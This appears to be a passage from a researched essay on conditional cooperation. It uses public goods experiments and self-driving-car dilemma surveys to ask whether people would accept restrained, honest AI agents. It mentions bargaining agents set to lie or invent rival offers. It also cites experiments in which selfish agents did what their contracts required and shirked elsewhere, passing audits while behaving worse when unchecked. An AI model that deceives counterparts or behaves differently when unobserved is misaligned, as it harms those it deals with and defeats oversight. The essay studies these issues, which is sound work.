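The changes were systematic. Baader and colleagues point to models in which people give some weight to another person's payoff when they themselves are better off. In these models, a second mover returns cooperation if that weight is above (T − R) / (T − S). When T rose from 600 to 800 in a game with S at 180, the required weight rose from about 0.24 to 0.48. The share of conditionally cooperative strategies fell from 44% to 27% among online workers, but only from 36% to 32% among students.

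For the machine-parts firms, the required weight is 0.4. An owner who gives the other firm's payoff a weight above 0.4 when ahead, and no weight when behind, would be honest with an honest firm and lie to a dishonest one. Huang and colleagues' λ could not produce this pattern with the same payoffs, because it applies whether the agent is ahead or behind.

Random error could also make selfish players appear to respond to the payoffs in this way, so Baader and colleagues ran a second study, in which 97 students decided how to reply to cooperation in 64 games. They estimated each student's concern for the other player separately from their tendency to make mistakes. About two thirds gave the other player's earnings significant positive weight. Only 12% always chose whatever paid them most, and 6% always cooperated. The third question therefore has to state how much the respondent would gain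 from exploitation and how much the other side would lose, since many people's answers will depend on both amounts.

These second movers had human partners, and people treat machines worse. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people acted significantly less prosocially towards artificial agents than towards humans. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes participants who expected artificial counterparts to be as cooperative as humans but were still keen to exploit them, so assurance did not make them restrained. When agents bargain for principals, however, a person or firm bears the loss, and a survey should remind respondents of that.

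### Errors in the answers

Participants in these experiments paid for their generosity, whereas a survey respondent can promise restraint without giving anything up. Respondents also have a reason to give a flattering answer to the third question, since few people like to admit they would cheat someone who could not cheat them back. Both problems would produce too many yeses and make the assurance-game view look better than it should.

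A related risk is to treat approval of a product as willingness to use it. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) covered 12 possible uses for agents with social skills. For every use, people were much more willing to have such agents available to others than to use one themselves. Surveys on self-driving cars have found a similar gap.

People also underestimate how willing others are to contribute. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of others in their country would say yes, according to Our World in Data. The guesses were too low in every country.

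An error of this size could keep conditional cooperators from choosing restrained agents. If they choose one only when they expect at least half of their counterparts to be restrained, they will do so when they expect 69% but not when they expect 43%. Publishing the true share might then be enough to change their behaviour, without any penalty.

The climate figures do not show that this would work, though. The survey compared respondents' guesses about what others would say with what people did say. If many of the 69% would not pay, the pessimistic guess may be closer to how people would behave. To check this, the supplement to the survey compares the stated willingness of 2,000 people with how much real money they donated to a climate charity. A survey on AI agents would need a similar check.

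The 69% is also not a count of conditional cooperators, because the income question did not mention what anyone else would do. The survey also found that 89% wanted more political action, a result closer to the second of the three questions. But some of those people may want governments to act because they would rather not give anything themselves.

### Testing firms

A firm's public statements are weak evidence of its preferences, because it has customers and regulators to impress. How it acts when a rule does not apply to it, or when nobody is checking, is better evidence. For example, suppose a law required honest sales agents from every wholesaler with more than 50 employees. A wholesaler with 45 employees would be exempt while its much larger rivals were bound. If it keeps its agent honest anyway, it may value restraint for its own sake. If it campaigned for both the law and its own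 exemption, it probably wanted to free-ride.

A firm below the limit could also be honest for other reasons. The small wholesaler may use the same ready-made agent as its larger rivals, or expect to pass 50 employees next year. Its dishonesty is also ambiguous if it competes mainly with other exempt firms, because it may be lying in self-defence. The test works best where the law binds nearly all of a firm's rivals.

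Repeat business also makes the two motives harder to tell apart, because a firm may be honest only to protect future sales. In *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, players met repeatedly with no fixed end. Letting one player see the other's move before choosing raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were moderate, but made little difference when they were very weak or very strong. Assurance can therefore matter a lot even to players who care only about future profit. A regulator who wants to know how a firm behaves without the prospect of future sales has to look at one-off deals.

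The regulator could send test buyers who seem uninformed and unlikely to return, and compare how the firm's agent treats them with how it behaves in conversations the firm knows the regulator will read. The selfish agents in Huang and colleagues' experiments did what their contract required and shirked on whatever it did not cover, so they would pass an audit of the contract but fail this comparison.

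### What surveys on AI agents have asked

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the third question about AI agents. Most surveys have dealt with people's control over their own agents. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, which surveyed more than a thousand people, about eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings, even if this made the agents slower. That shows a willingness to give up speed for protection from an agent's mistakes, but not whether people would give up money to protect a counterpart.

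The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents after receiving balanced information. They were more open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final step. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent. That answer concerns agents used by other people, and a free rider would give it too, while hoping that his own agent could pass for human.

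The same ambiguity affects *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), in which 49% of respondents said they wanted truthfulness, more than named any other value. A user can want an assistant that never lies to him and still be glad when it misleads a seller. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) is a little more relevant because it concerns AI that holds people to moral rules. Participants found AI more acceptable in that role than in making moral decisions, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motives. But they did not have to say whether they would accept such an AI when they stood to profit from breaking the rule.

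In an early 2026 survey by Visa and the polling firm Morning Consult, 88% of business respondents said they would let AI agents negotiate directly with other AI agents, according to Chain Store Age. The reported results do not cover how those agents should behave, and Visa has a commercial interest in agents that buy things.

A survey could easily ask the missing question. Respondents would imagine buying a used bicycle in a market where no seller's agent can lie, then choose between an agent that can't lie either and one that could invent a rival offer to save them $10. The seller would lose the same $10, and nobody would find out. Researchers could vary the amount across respondents to see how large the gain must be before people choose the agent that can lie. In a paid version, respondents would send the agent they chose to buy a real bicycle and keep whatever it saved.

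## How many people cooperate when they expect others to?

Since 2001, economists have studied a version of the third question with the *public goods game*, in which each member of a group can pay real money into a common project that benefits the whole group.

In the usual form, four players receive 20 tokens each and privately decide how many to give and how many to keep. Each token given returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the giver. The group therefore receives 1.6 tokens for each token given, while the giver loses a net 0.6. If a player gives g and all four give G in total, the player earns 20 − g + 0.4G. The table shows one player's earnings in four extreme cases.

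| | The other three give 20 each | The other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Player gives 20** | 32 | 8 |
| **Player gives nothing** | 44 | 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma for four people, with T at 44, R at 32, P at 20 and S at 8. Giving everything costs a player 12 tokens whatever the others do, so someone who cares only about money should give nothing, even if they are sure the others will give everything.

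Someone who dislikes being better off than the others may match what they give. If everyone else gives 10 tokens and she gives 9, she gains 0.6 tokens and ends up one token ahead of each of them. She will give 10 if she dislikes being a token ahead more than she values the extra 0.6 tokens. Among four players like her, any equal whole-token contribution from 0 to 20 is stable, so the dilemma becomes an assurance game with 21 equilibria.

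### A contribution for every case

An ordinary round of this game can't show why a player gave nothing. She may be selfish, or she may have expected the others to give nothing. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated these two explanations with a version of the *strategy method*, in which players state in advance what they would do in every situation that could arise.

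The 44 participants, students at the University of Zurich, each made two decisions. First, they chose an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would give. Then they filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each average contribution of the other three players from 0 to 20, and wrote in each row what they would give. A die roll then picked one player in each group whose contribution would come from the table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8. Their average is 6, so row 6 of the fourth player's table applies. If the entry there is 5, the total is 23 and the fourth player earns 24.2 tokens. Since any player's table could count, a generous entry in any row could cost that player money.

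The last row comes close to the third question. In that row, the other three players have given everything, and they can't retaliate because the group plays only once. A selfish player enters 0 in every row.

Thirteen of the 44 students (30%) contributed nothing, whatever the others gave. Twenty-two (50%) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Six (14%) roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. The six would be hard for any survey on restraint to classify, because they would look cooperative in a half-honest market but exploit a fully honest one.

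Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest gave somewhat less than the others did, and only 12% of the entries in the 22 tables were above the others' average.

### Larger samples and other countries

Forty-four students from one university are a small sample, but replications have found the same pattern. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found that conditional cooperation was the most common type and free-riding was frequent. Players who gave a substantial amount regardless of what others gave were very rare, which suggests that few people would adopt restraint first and keep it if nobody followed. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), which added 845 participants in Lausanne, reports that the average share of conditional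 cooperators in the 2018 review was 62%.

The share of conditional cooperators may vary between countries. In a 2008 study, Martin Kocher and colleagues classed 81% of American participants as conditional cooperators, but only 44% of Austrians and 42% of Japanese. Each country had only 36 participants, so much of that gap could be chance. A 2009 Russian replication, listed in FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found about as many conditional cooperators as in Zurich but a different mix of other types.

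A more recent Hungarian survey, *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025), used the same kind of table with 265 people, most of them students, and imaginary money. Under the original rule, 80% were conditional cooperators and 7% were free riders. These figures probably overstate cooperation, because being generous cost the participants no real money.

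The survey's main contribution is its criticism of the rule, which counts anyone whose contributions reliably rise with the others' as a conditional cooperator, even a player who gives 5 tokens when everyone else gives 20. Under a stricter sorting of the same answers, 43% of respondents matched the others exactly and another 17% always gave at least as much. A further 14% were classed as "conditional free riders", who gave more when others did but never more than the others' average. In Lausanne, where the tokens were worth money, only 10% matched exactly.

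Some researchers measure how steeply each person's contribution rises with the others' average contribution, rather than sorting people into categories. *The determinants of trust* does this with large representative samples from six OECD countries. A slope of 1 means a person gives one more token for each extra token the others give on average, and a slope of 0 means the person gives the same amount whatever the others give.

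People's types are only moderately stable. *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022) reviews several studies that tested the same people repeatedly. In one, half the participants chose the same strategy three times over five months, and 71% of that half were conditional cooperators. In another, only 37% kept the same strategy through five repetitions. In two others, conditional cooperation became less common with repetition.

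### Why contributions fall

In most experiments that repeat the game, players start by giving a fair amount and end up giving little, even though half or more of them may be willing to match what others give.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, studied why cooperation declines by measuring preferences and beliefs in the same 140 people. Each participant filled in a contribution table, which showed that 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Participants also played ten ordinary rounds, in new random groups each time. Before learning the result of each round, they guessed the others' average contribution and earned a little extra for a good guess. Contributions started at about 8 tokens on average, and both contributions and guesses fell in all six sessions.

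Players moved their guesses about what the others would give only part of the way towards what they had just seen. A player's new guess was about 0.569 times the old guess, plus 0.415 times what the others had just given, plus 0.118.

Players gave less than they expected the others to give. In the average contribution table, a player gave 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token the others gave, or about 5.2 tokens when the others gave 10. In the actual rounds, players gave more than their tables specified, possibly because they hoped to encourage the others. A player's contribution was about 0.666 times what the player expected the others to give, plus 0.242 times the relevant table entry, minus 0.473. Someone who expected 10 tokens from the others would give about 7.4.

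The next table applies these estimates to four identical players, none of them free riders, who all begin by expecting 10 tokens from each other.

| Round | Each expects the others to give | Each gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

In every round, each player is a little disappointed, lowers her expectations, and gives a little less than she now expects from the others, which disappoints them in turn. By round 10, someone who saw only the contributions might think the players were selfish.

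Fischbacher and Gächter ran simulations to find out why contributions declined. When simulated players formed beliefs as the real players had, but contributed exactly what they expected others to, contributions stayed near their starting level, so pessimism did not cause the decline. When every simulated player used the same average contribution table, contributions fell almost as they had in the laboratory, but levelled off earlier.

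Free riders speed up the decline. Suppose three players each give whatever the other three gave on average in the previous round, and a fourth always gives nothing. If the three start by giving 12 tokens each, they each give 8 in the second round, 5.3 in the third and 3.6 in the fourth. They are perfect conditional cooperators, but their giving still falls toward zero because they can't withhold tokens from the free rider without also withholding them from each other.

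In *Heterogeneous Agents in Public Goods Experiments*, Burlando and Guala (2005) had people play in mixed groups, then classified them and regrouped them with others of their own type. The sorted groups gave more on average than the mixed ones. Fischbacher and Gächter note that punishment and communication can also keep contributions up.

The decline suggests that restraint on AI agents could weaken over time if it comes in degrees. If firms can set their sales agents to be slightly less candid than the agents they expect to meet, candour can fall even though every firm wanted roughly to match the rest. This gradual fall couldn't happen if the only choice were between an agent that can lie and one that can't. But people who would have given 7 tokens when they expected others to give 10 would then have to choose one or the other, and some might choose the agent that can lie.

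### Do the players understand the game?

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) doubted the assumption behind these results, that people give more when others do because they care about fairness or about the other players. When people played with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution, they divided into the same types as they do when playing with humans. People who misunderstood how to maximise their income also tended to give more, and passing the standard control questions did not guarantee that a player understood the game.

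The Lausanne experiment tested the objection on a much larger scale. Each participant filled in two contribution tables for real money, one for a group with three other people and one for a group with three computers that contributed at random. The instructions said that only the participant's own earnings were at stake in the computer game.

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
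| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Only 7% of participants cooperated conditionally with people and free rode with computers, as they would if they cared purely about fairness. Another 65% cooperated conditionally with both. Some participants received a computer-game table already filled in with zeros and would have earned the most by leaving it unchanged. Most of them still changed it, and 58% filled it in as conditional cooperators.

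One likely explanation is that players mistake the game for a stag hunt. In earlier experiments, many participants thought the contribution that would earn them the most depended on what the others gave. Such players give more when others do because they believe they will earn more that way. This would be a serious problem for the assurance-game view, because these players would actually be in a prisoner's dilemma. They would stop cooperating once they understood their real payoffs, even if they were sure everyone else would cooperate.

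The 7% is too low as an estimate of how many people would return restraint, though, because it leaves out everyone who matches others out of habit and does the same with computers. Such a habit would lead someone to be honest with an honest counterpart whether or not they cared about that person. The Lausanne researchers consider this possibility and reply that if people misapply habits to computers, they may also misapply them in one-off games with strangers, so laboratory behavior would still be a poor guide to what people want.

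Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which choice would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. This made no significant difference to their contribution tables, or to their contributions and beliefs when they played repeatedly. If confusion were the main cause of giving, the explanation should have reduced it.

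In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants extra training and then compared how they played with human and computer partners. This time the mix of player types differed significantly between the two, and people gave more to humans. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that players who still gave to computers were mostly following social norms.

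Participants may have learned less from the training than it seemed. When Wang and colleagues asked them how much to give to earn the most if the others had given a particular amount, at most 4% got it wrong. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in the second of the two experiments failed the more general question from 2016, whether the best-paying contribution depends on what the others give. It doesn't, since keeping a token always pays 0.6 more than giving it. They also cite an earlier study of 2,042 people by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, in which about 40% misunderstood the game despite passing a quiz, and confusion affected the mix of types. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) wrote a separate reply to Wang and colleagues, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion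 cannot explain cooperative behavior*.

Another way to find out why people match each other is to change the incentives and see how their strategies respond. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) used this method to explain the behaviour of a distinct group of "strong" conditional cooperators, who made up about a quarter of participants in the standard game.

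The two-player games described earlier are harder to misread. In the experiment by Gächter, Lee and Sefton, participants answered eight questions about the payoffs before every game. Second movers were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would have cost the first mover more. A player who had only misjudged her own interest would have no obvious reason to respond to the other person's loss. The share of strategies that returned cooperation in these games was somewhat below the 62% average in the public goods experiments.

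Researchers also disagree about why contributions decline. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* describes an experiment that varied whether players could see their own earnings and whether they could see what others gave. Contributions fell most when players could see their earnings, whether or not they could also see what others gave. On this account, people give at first because they are unsure which choice earns them the most, and stop when they find out. More than half of the participants also said they wanted to make as much money as possible.

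Learning can't fully explain why contributions fall, because players in a 1988 experiment by James Andreoni began contributing again when the game restarted. If they had simply learned that giving loses money, the restart should have changed nothing. Learning and disappointment with other players may both reduce giving. Evidence that others are still giving should help a disappointed conditional cooperator, but a confused player who has learned that keeping tokens earns more would need a change in the payoffs.

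### From tokens to sales agents

Filling in a contribution table is a little like instructing an AI agent, because the player decides in advance how to treat generous and selfish partners and the experimenters carry out the decision. A principal could tell a bargaining agent to be candid with counterparts that prove candid and guarded with the rest. Experiments in which machines act for people test whether principals would cooperate as much through such an agent as they do in person.

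The most obvious difference is the amount of money at stake. In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, a player in the game with the contribution table gained 4.20 Swiss francs, less than $4 at the time, by keeping all 20 tokens instead of contributing them. A user might save about that much when an agent lies about a used bicycle, but a wholesaler might earn far more from a year of invented quotes. The two-player games suggest that this difference matters, since fewer people returned cooperation when the temptation was larger.

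Players in the laboratory also know that they are grouped with three anonymous others, that everyone faces the same rules, and, after each round, how much the group gave. A firm in an anonymous market may not know whether its last counterpart's agent was restrained, because a successful lie goes undetected. Its beliefs about other firms' agents will depend on the lies that are discovered. The firm could be too optimistic while most deception goes unnoticed, then become much more pessimistic after a scandal, even if agents are behaving no worse than before.

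In one respect, bargaining favours restraint more than the public goods game does, because a firm can stop dealing with a counterpart it catches lying. Honest firms could then end up dealing mostly with each other, like the sorted groups in Burlando and Guala's experiment. This only works if firms can recognise a counterpart they have met before, and they could not recognise an agent that traded under a new name each week.

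The participants were also spending their own money, while a manager who gives up profit to keep a sales agent honest is spending the owners' money. The manager may have to justify that to people who never agreed to match anyone's restraint. Managers also tend to decide in groups, and in some other economic games groups have played closer to the selfish equilibrium than individuals have. Confusion is less likely to last in a firm because, while a student who plays a single round may never find out that giving cost her money, a sales department that compares its earnings from honest and dishonest agents will soon know how much it loses by being honest.

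## Why do people approve of self-sacrificing cars but not want to buy them?

In the public goods games, a generous player gave up a few francs at most. Surveys on self-driving cars describe a much larger sacrifice. Suppose a car cannot brake in time and must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. A *self-sacrificing* car swerves if that saves more lives, while a *protective* car saves its passenger no matter how many pedestrians it kills. The self-sacrificing car is a kind of restrained agent, with the owner as its principal and the pedestrians as third parties.

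### Six surveys from 2015

The best-known evidence comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), published in *Science* in 2016. They ran six online surveys with US residents from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They paid each respondent 25 cents and excluded anyone who failed an easy question about the scenario, typically about 10% of a sample.

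In Study 1, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When asked how makers should program cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. Study 2 varied the number of pedestrians for 451 respondents. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

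Study 3 asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative in the car, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale on average. They then rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for the protective car and 19 for the self-sacrificing one.

In Study 4, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, once for how moral each program was, once for how comfortable they would be with it in other people's cars, and once for how likely they would be to buy a car that used it. A program that would kill the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for comfort with it in other people's cars, and 33 for likelihood of buying.

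Bonnefon and colleagues call this the classic signature of a social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to free-ride. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which tests fine-tuned language models on the same dilemma, also describes a free-rider problem. But conditional cooperators, who would buy a self-sacrificing car if most others did, could have given the same answers if they expected most others to buy protective cars.

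### A law that put buyers off

The last two surveys asked about regulation. In Study 5, 376 people considered either a human driver who could sacrifice themselves or a computer that could sacrifice its passenger to save one or ten pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice as equally moral for the driver and the computer, with a median of 70 out of 100. Their average agreement with a law requiring the sacrifice was below 50 in every scenario, though they were more willing to apply such a law to computers than to human drivers.

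The 393 participants in Study 6 imagined riding alone, with a relative or with their own child. They said whether the government had a duty to require cars to minimise casualties, and how likely they were to consider buying a car with and without such a rule. The median likelihood was 59 without the rule and 21 with it.

On the assurance view, a rule that binds every self-driving car should make people more willing to accept a self-sacrificing one. The table compares the median answers from Studies 3 and 6.

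| | No rule for anyone's car | A rule for every self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| **Own car self-sacrificing** | 19 (Study 3) | 21 (Study 6) |
| **Own car protective** | 50 (Study 3) | Not asked |

The 19 and the 21 come from different people and slightly different scenarios, so comparing them could hide a small effect. Still, the rule did not make the sacrifice noticeably more attractive.

Respondents may have been unwilling to die for strangers, whatever other people's cars did. This only partly fits the rival view, because free riders in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a rule that binds everyone, and most of these respondents did not. They behaved more like the two online shops that earned more when both deceived their customers. A parent who pictures a child in the passenger seat, and nobody in the family on foot, sees little to gain from a rule that protects pedestrians.

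Some respondents may have objected to government control more than to the sacrifice, which could also explain part of the drop. In Study 6, average support for government regulation was below the midpoint of the scale even when respondents imagined only themselves being sacrificed to save ten pedestrians.

Finally, even if a law required every self-driving car to be self-sacrificing, respondents did not have to buy one. They could keep driving their old cars, and would still be safer on foot if other people bought regulated cars. In *The moral psychology of AI and the ethical opt-out problem*, Bonnefon calls this refusal to use a machine whose ethics one dislikes the "ethical opt-out".

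None of the six surveys asked which car people would choose if the law restricted everyone else's choice but not their own. This is the third question of the test for free-riding, and its cell in the table is empty. Answers to it would help to separate these explanations.

The respondents were also guessing about a product they could not buy. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), which looks back on this research, notes that fully autonomous cars were still not on sale, although Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2024. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap between 59 and 21 reflected very early opinion on a new public issue and might not last.

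### Personal and mandatory settings

In 2017, the philosophers Gogoll and Müller argued for a *mandatory ethics setting*, the same for every car, over a *personal ethics setting* chosen by each owner. Bracanović summarizes their argument and rejects it in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. They predict that if owners can choose, those willing to sacrifice themselves will notice that selfish owners are taking advantage of them and switch to the selfish setting too. More people will then die, and everyone's risk of dying will rise. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to impose an industry standard that requires manufacturers to follow the rule "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

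Some invented numbers show why this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in a city of a million people, 12 cars a year must kill either their only passenger or five pedestrians, and that everyone rides and walks as often as everyone else. The table gives one person's yearly chance of dying this way, in deaths per million.

| Own car | Everyone else's cars | Risk as passenger | Risk on foot | Total |
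|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | Self-sacrificing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-sacrificing | Self-sacrificing | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Protective | Protective | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Self-sacrificing | Protective | 12 | 60 | 72 |

Since a lower risk is better, the rows are in the order T, R, P, S. A protective car lowers its owner's risk by 12 whatever the others buy, but if everyone buys one, each person's risk is 60, compared with 12 if everyone buys a self-sacrificing car. A mandatory setting would prevent this.

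The rule would not serve everyone equally, however. Someone who spends less than a fifth as much time on foot as the average person has a pedestrian risk below 12 even when all cars are protective, so she is safer without the rule. At the other extreme, an owner who values each stranger's life at more than a fifth of his own would buy the self-sacrificing car whatever others did, since it saves five people for every passenger it kills.

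The most practical objection to mandating self-sacrificing cars is that people can refuse to buy them. Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 600 people a year, and that if everyone switched to self-driving cars, 60 would die with protective cars and 12 with self-sacrificing ones. The switch would save 540 lives a year without a mandate and 588 with one. If the number of lives saved is proportional to the number of self-driving cars, a mandate would lead to more deaths overall if it deterred more than about 8% of buyers. The real threshold is probably even lower, because the example treats every remaining death as the result of a dilemma, and such dilemmas are rare.

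Bonnefon and colleagues raised this concern about delayed adoption in 2015. *All things equal*, a study of experts on self-driving cars, reports that some researchers have used it to argue that cars that protect their passengers could save more lives overall, because more people would buy them. The argument depends on how many buyers a mandate for self-sacrificing cars would put off, and hypothetical purchases are a poor guide to that. Some of those buyers might also change their minds after seeing the cars on the road for a few years, in which case the mandate would only delay the benefit.

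Bracanović objects to both settings on moral grounds. A selfish personal setting uses other people merely as a means to the owner's survival, without their consent. A mandatory one lets the state do the same to passengers and takes an ethical decision out of their hands. A majority vote for the mandate would not make it right. Bracanović also makes an objection that a utilitarian could accept. If a hospital killed one healthy patient to give organs to five dying ones, it would save four lives on balance, but people who knew about the practice would be afraid to visit a doctor. They could similarly fear riding in a car known to sacrifice its passengers.

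Bracanović's alternative is a car with no ethics setting, that is, no rule for choosing one human life over another. This would also take the choice away from buyers, so nobody could gain an advantage by choosing a selfish setting. But the car would still have to act, and if it braked and stayed in its lane in the invented city, it would hit the five pedestrians, just as a protective car would.

Germany has adopted a partial mandate. Its Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 requires a self-driving car's accident-avoidance system to put human life first and forbids it to weigh people by personal characteristics such as age. A 2022 decree adds that a car must not rank the safety of other road users below that of its occupants. These rules forbid the protective car that respondents in the American surveys preferred. They do not require the self-sacrificing car those respondents were reluctant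 to buy, because neither text requires a car to save the larger number of people. A government ethics commission had been divided on that question in 2017.

Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, considers a compromise in which the car chooses at random between sacrificing and protecting its user. If every car in the invented city swerved half the time, each person's risk would be 36, with 6 as a passenger and 30 on foot. An owner could still cut her risk by 6 if she switched to a protective car, so the prisoner's dilemma would remain. But the temptation to switch would be half as large as with a car that always swerves, and fewer buyers might opt out of a mandate that gave them an even chance of being protected.

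### Risk, and what other owners do

The early surveys mostly described certain death. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) instead described a chance of serious injury or death. Participants programmed a simulated car either to hit a wall, which endangered the driver, or to drive on towards five pedestrians. In an experiment with 276 people, they chose the wall more often when the driver's risk was low and the pedestrians' risk was high.

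Another 111 people could name the level of risk to the pedestrians at which their car should switch to the wall. On average, they named a level below the driver's own risk. However, someone who wanted only to minimise the expected number of injuries would switch as soon as each pedestrian's risk passed one fifth of the driver's.

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey that used interactive pictures of everyday driving. Respondents were willing to take risks themselves for the benefit of other road users. Asking about certain death may therefore understate people's willingness to accept restraint in most real situations.

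The fourth experiment by de Melo and colleagues changed what participants believed about other owners while leaving them free to choose. The 200 participants faced three scenarios in which the risk to the driver was always 90% and the risk to the pedestrians was 10%, 50% or 90%. One group read that 55%, 70% and 85% of earlier participants had chosen the wall at those three levels, and the other read that 5%, 20% and 35% had. After each scenario, participants also saw the choices of three supposed fellow owners, which a script had generated to match the percentages their group had read.

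People who expected others to choose the wall chose it significantly more often themselves, which gives some support to the assurance view. But participants may have taken the majority's choice as a guide to what was right or normal, which is different from returning a sacrifice. The crash was also simulated, so a generous choice put nobody in danger.

Many participants chose to have their car hit the wall even when they believed that most others did not. de Melo and colleagues present this as evidence against the prediction that all owners will end up choosing the selfish setting. But the test had only three scenarios, and generosity in the public goods experiments took longer than that to fade.

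### Designing a car and buying one

A Chinese survey suggests that selfish cars may be less popular than the early results implied. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people whether they would design a car to follow each of four principles and whether they would buy such a car.

| Principle | Would design it | Would buy it |
|---|---|---|
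| Save the larger number, even at the passenger's expense | 56% | 44% |
| Minimise the highest risk of death that anyone faces | 58% | 56% |
| Protect the passenger | 39% | 42% |
| Protect the passenger, but otherwise save the larger number | 84% | 77% |

The self-sacrificing car again lost support when people imagined buying it, but they were no more willing to buy the protective one. The most popular car was the hybrid in the last row, which does exactly what the protective car does when its passenger's life is at stake. It behaves better only when the choice is between groups of pedestrians, where the owner gives up nothing through the car's restraint.

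Sui suggests that the hybrid feels like a fair compromise. The wording may also have helped, since the hybrid's description mentioned saving the many while the protective car's emphasized sacrificing pedestrians. Everyone also saw the hybrid last, after three less appealing options. A survey on AI agents could produce a similar result if it offered an agent that was "honest whenever possible" without saying what the agent would do when a lie was profitable.

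How much buyers care about these programs depends on how researchers ask. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* (Gill, 2021) surveyed 1,006 Americans and 672 students, who rated the choice between passenger and pedestrian as more important than any of the technical, legal or other ethical problems on the list. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead had 1,032 Koreans choose between cars that differed in five ways, including price, yearly accident risk and who was liable for a crash. Whether the car protected the driver or the pedestrian had no significant effect on their choices. Lowering the accident risk had a significant effect, as did making the manufacturer or software developer liable instead of the driver.

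The second method is closer to real shopping, because people have to give up one thing to get another. An average effect near zero could still include buyers who want opposite things, and men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer protection for the driver. But the Korean result suggests that a self-sacrificing car could sell if it was safe and well insured enough.

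Other researchers have tried to close the gap by changing whose point of view people consider. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) objected that the original surveys showed the crash from the passenger's point of view, although every car buyer is also a pedestrian. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik then tested this explanation in three experiments with 300 people each. Some participants read that they were the passenger, and others that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians.

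In the first experiment, participants divided £50,000 between a self-sacrificing car and a protective one. Those who imagined themselves only as the passenger spent about £10,000 more on the protective car, while those who imagined they could be on either side spent about £30,000 more on the self-sacrificing one. The second experiment produced nearly the same reversal. In the third, people who considered both sides were also more willing to buy and ride in the self-sacrificing car, even when a relative was in the scenario with them.

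These effects are large, but they do not show that people would buy a self-sacrificing car for unselfish reasons. The researchers intended each participant to have an even chance of being in the car or on foot, but the scenario did not state the odds. A reader could assume that she was equally likely to be any of the 11 people. Swerving would then give her a 1 in 11 chance of dying, and staying on course a 10 in 11 chance, so a selfish reader would prefer the car that swerves.

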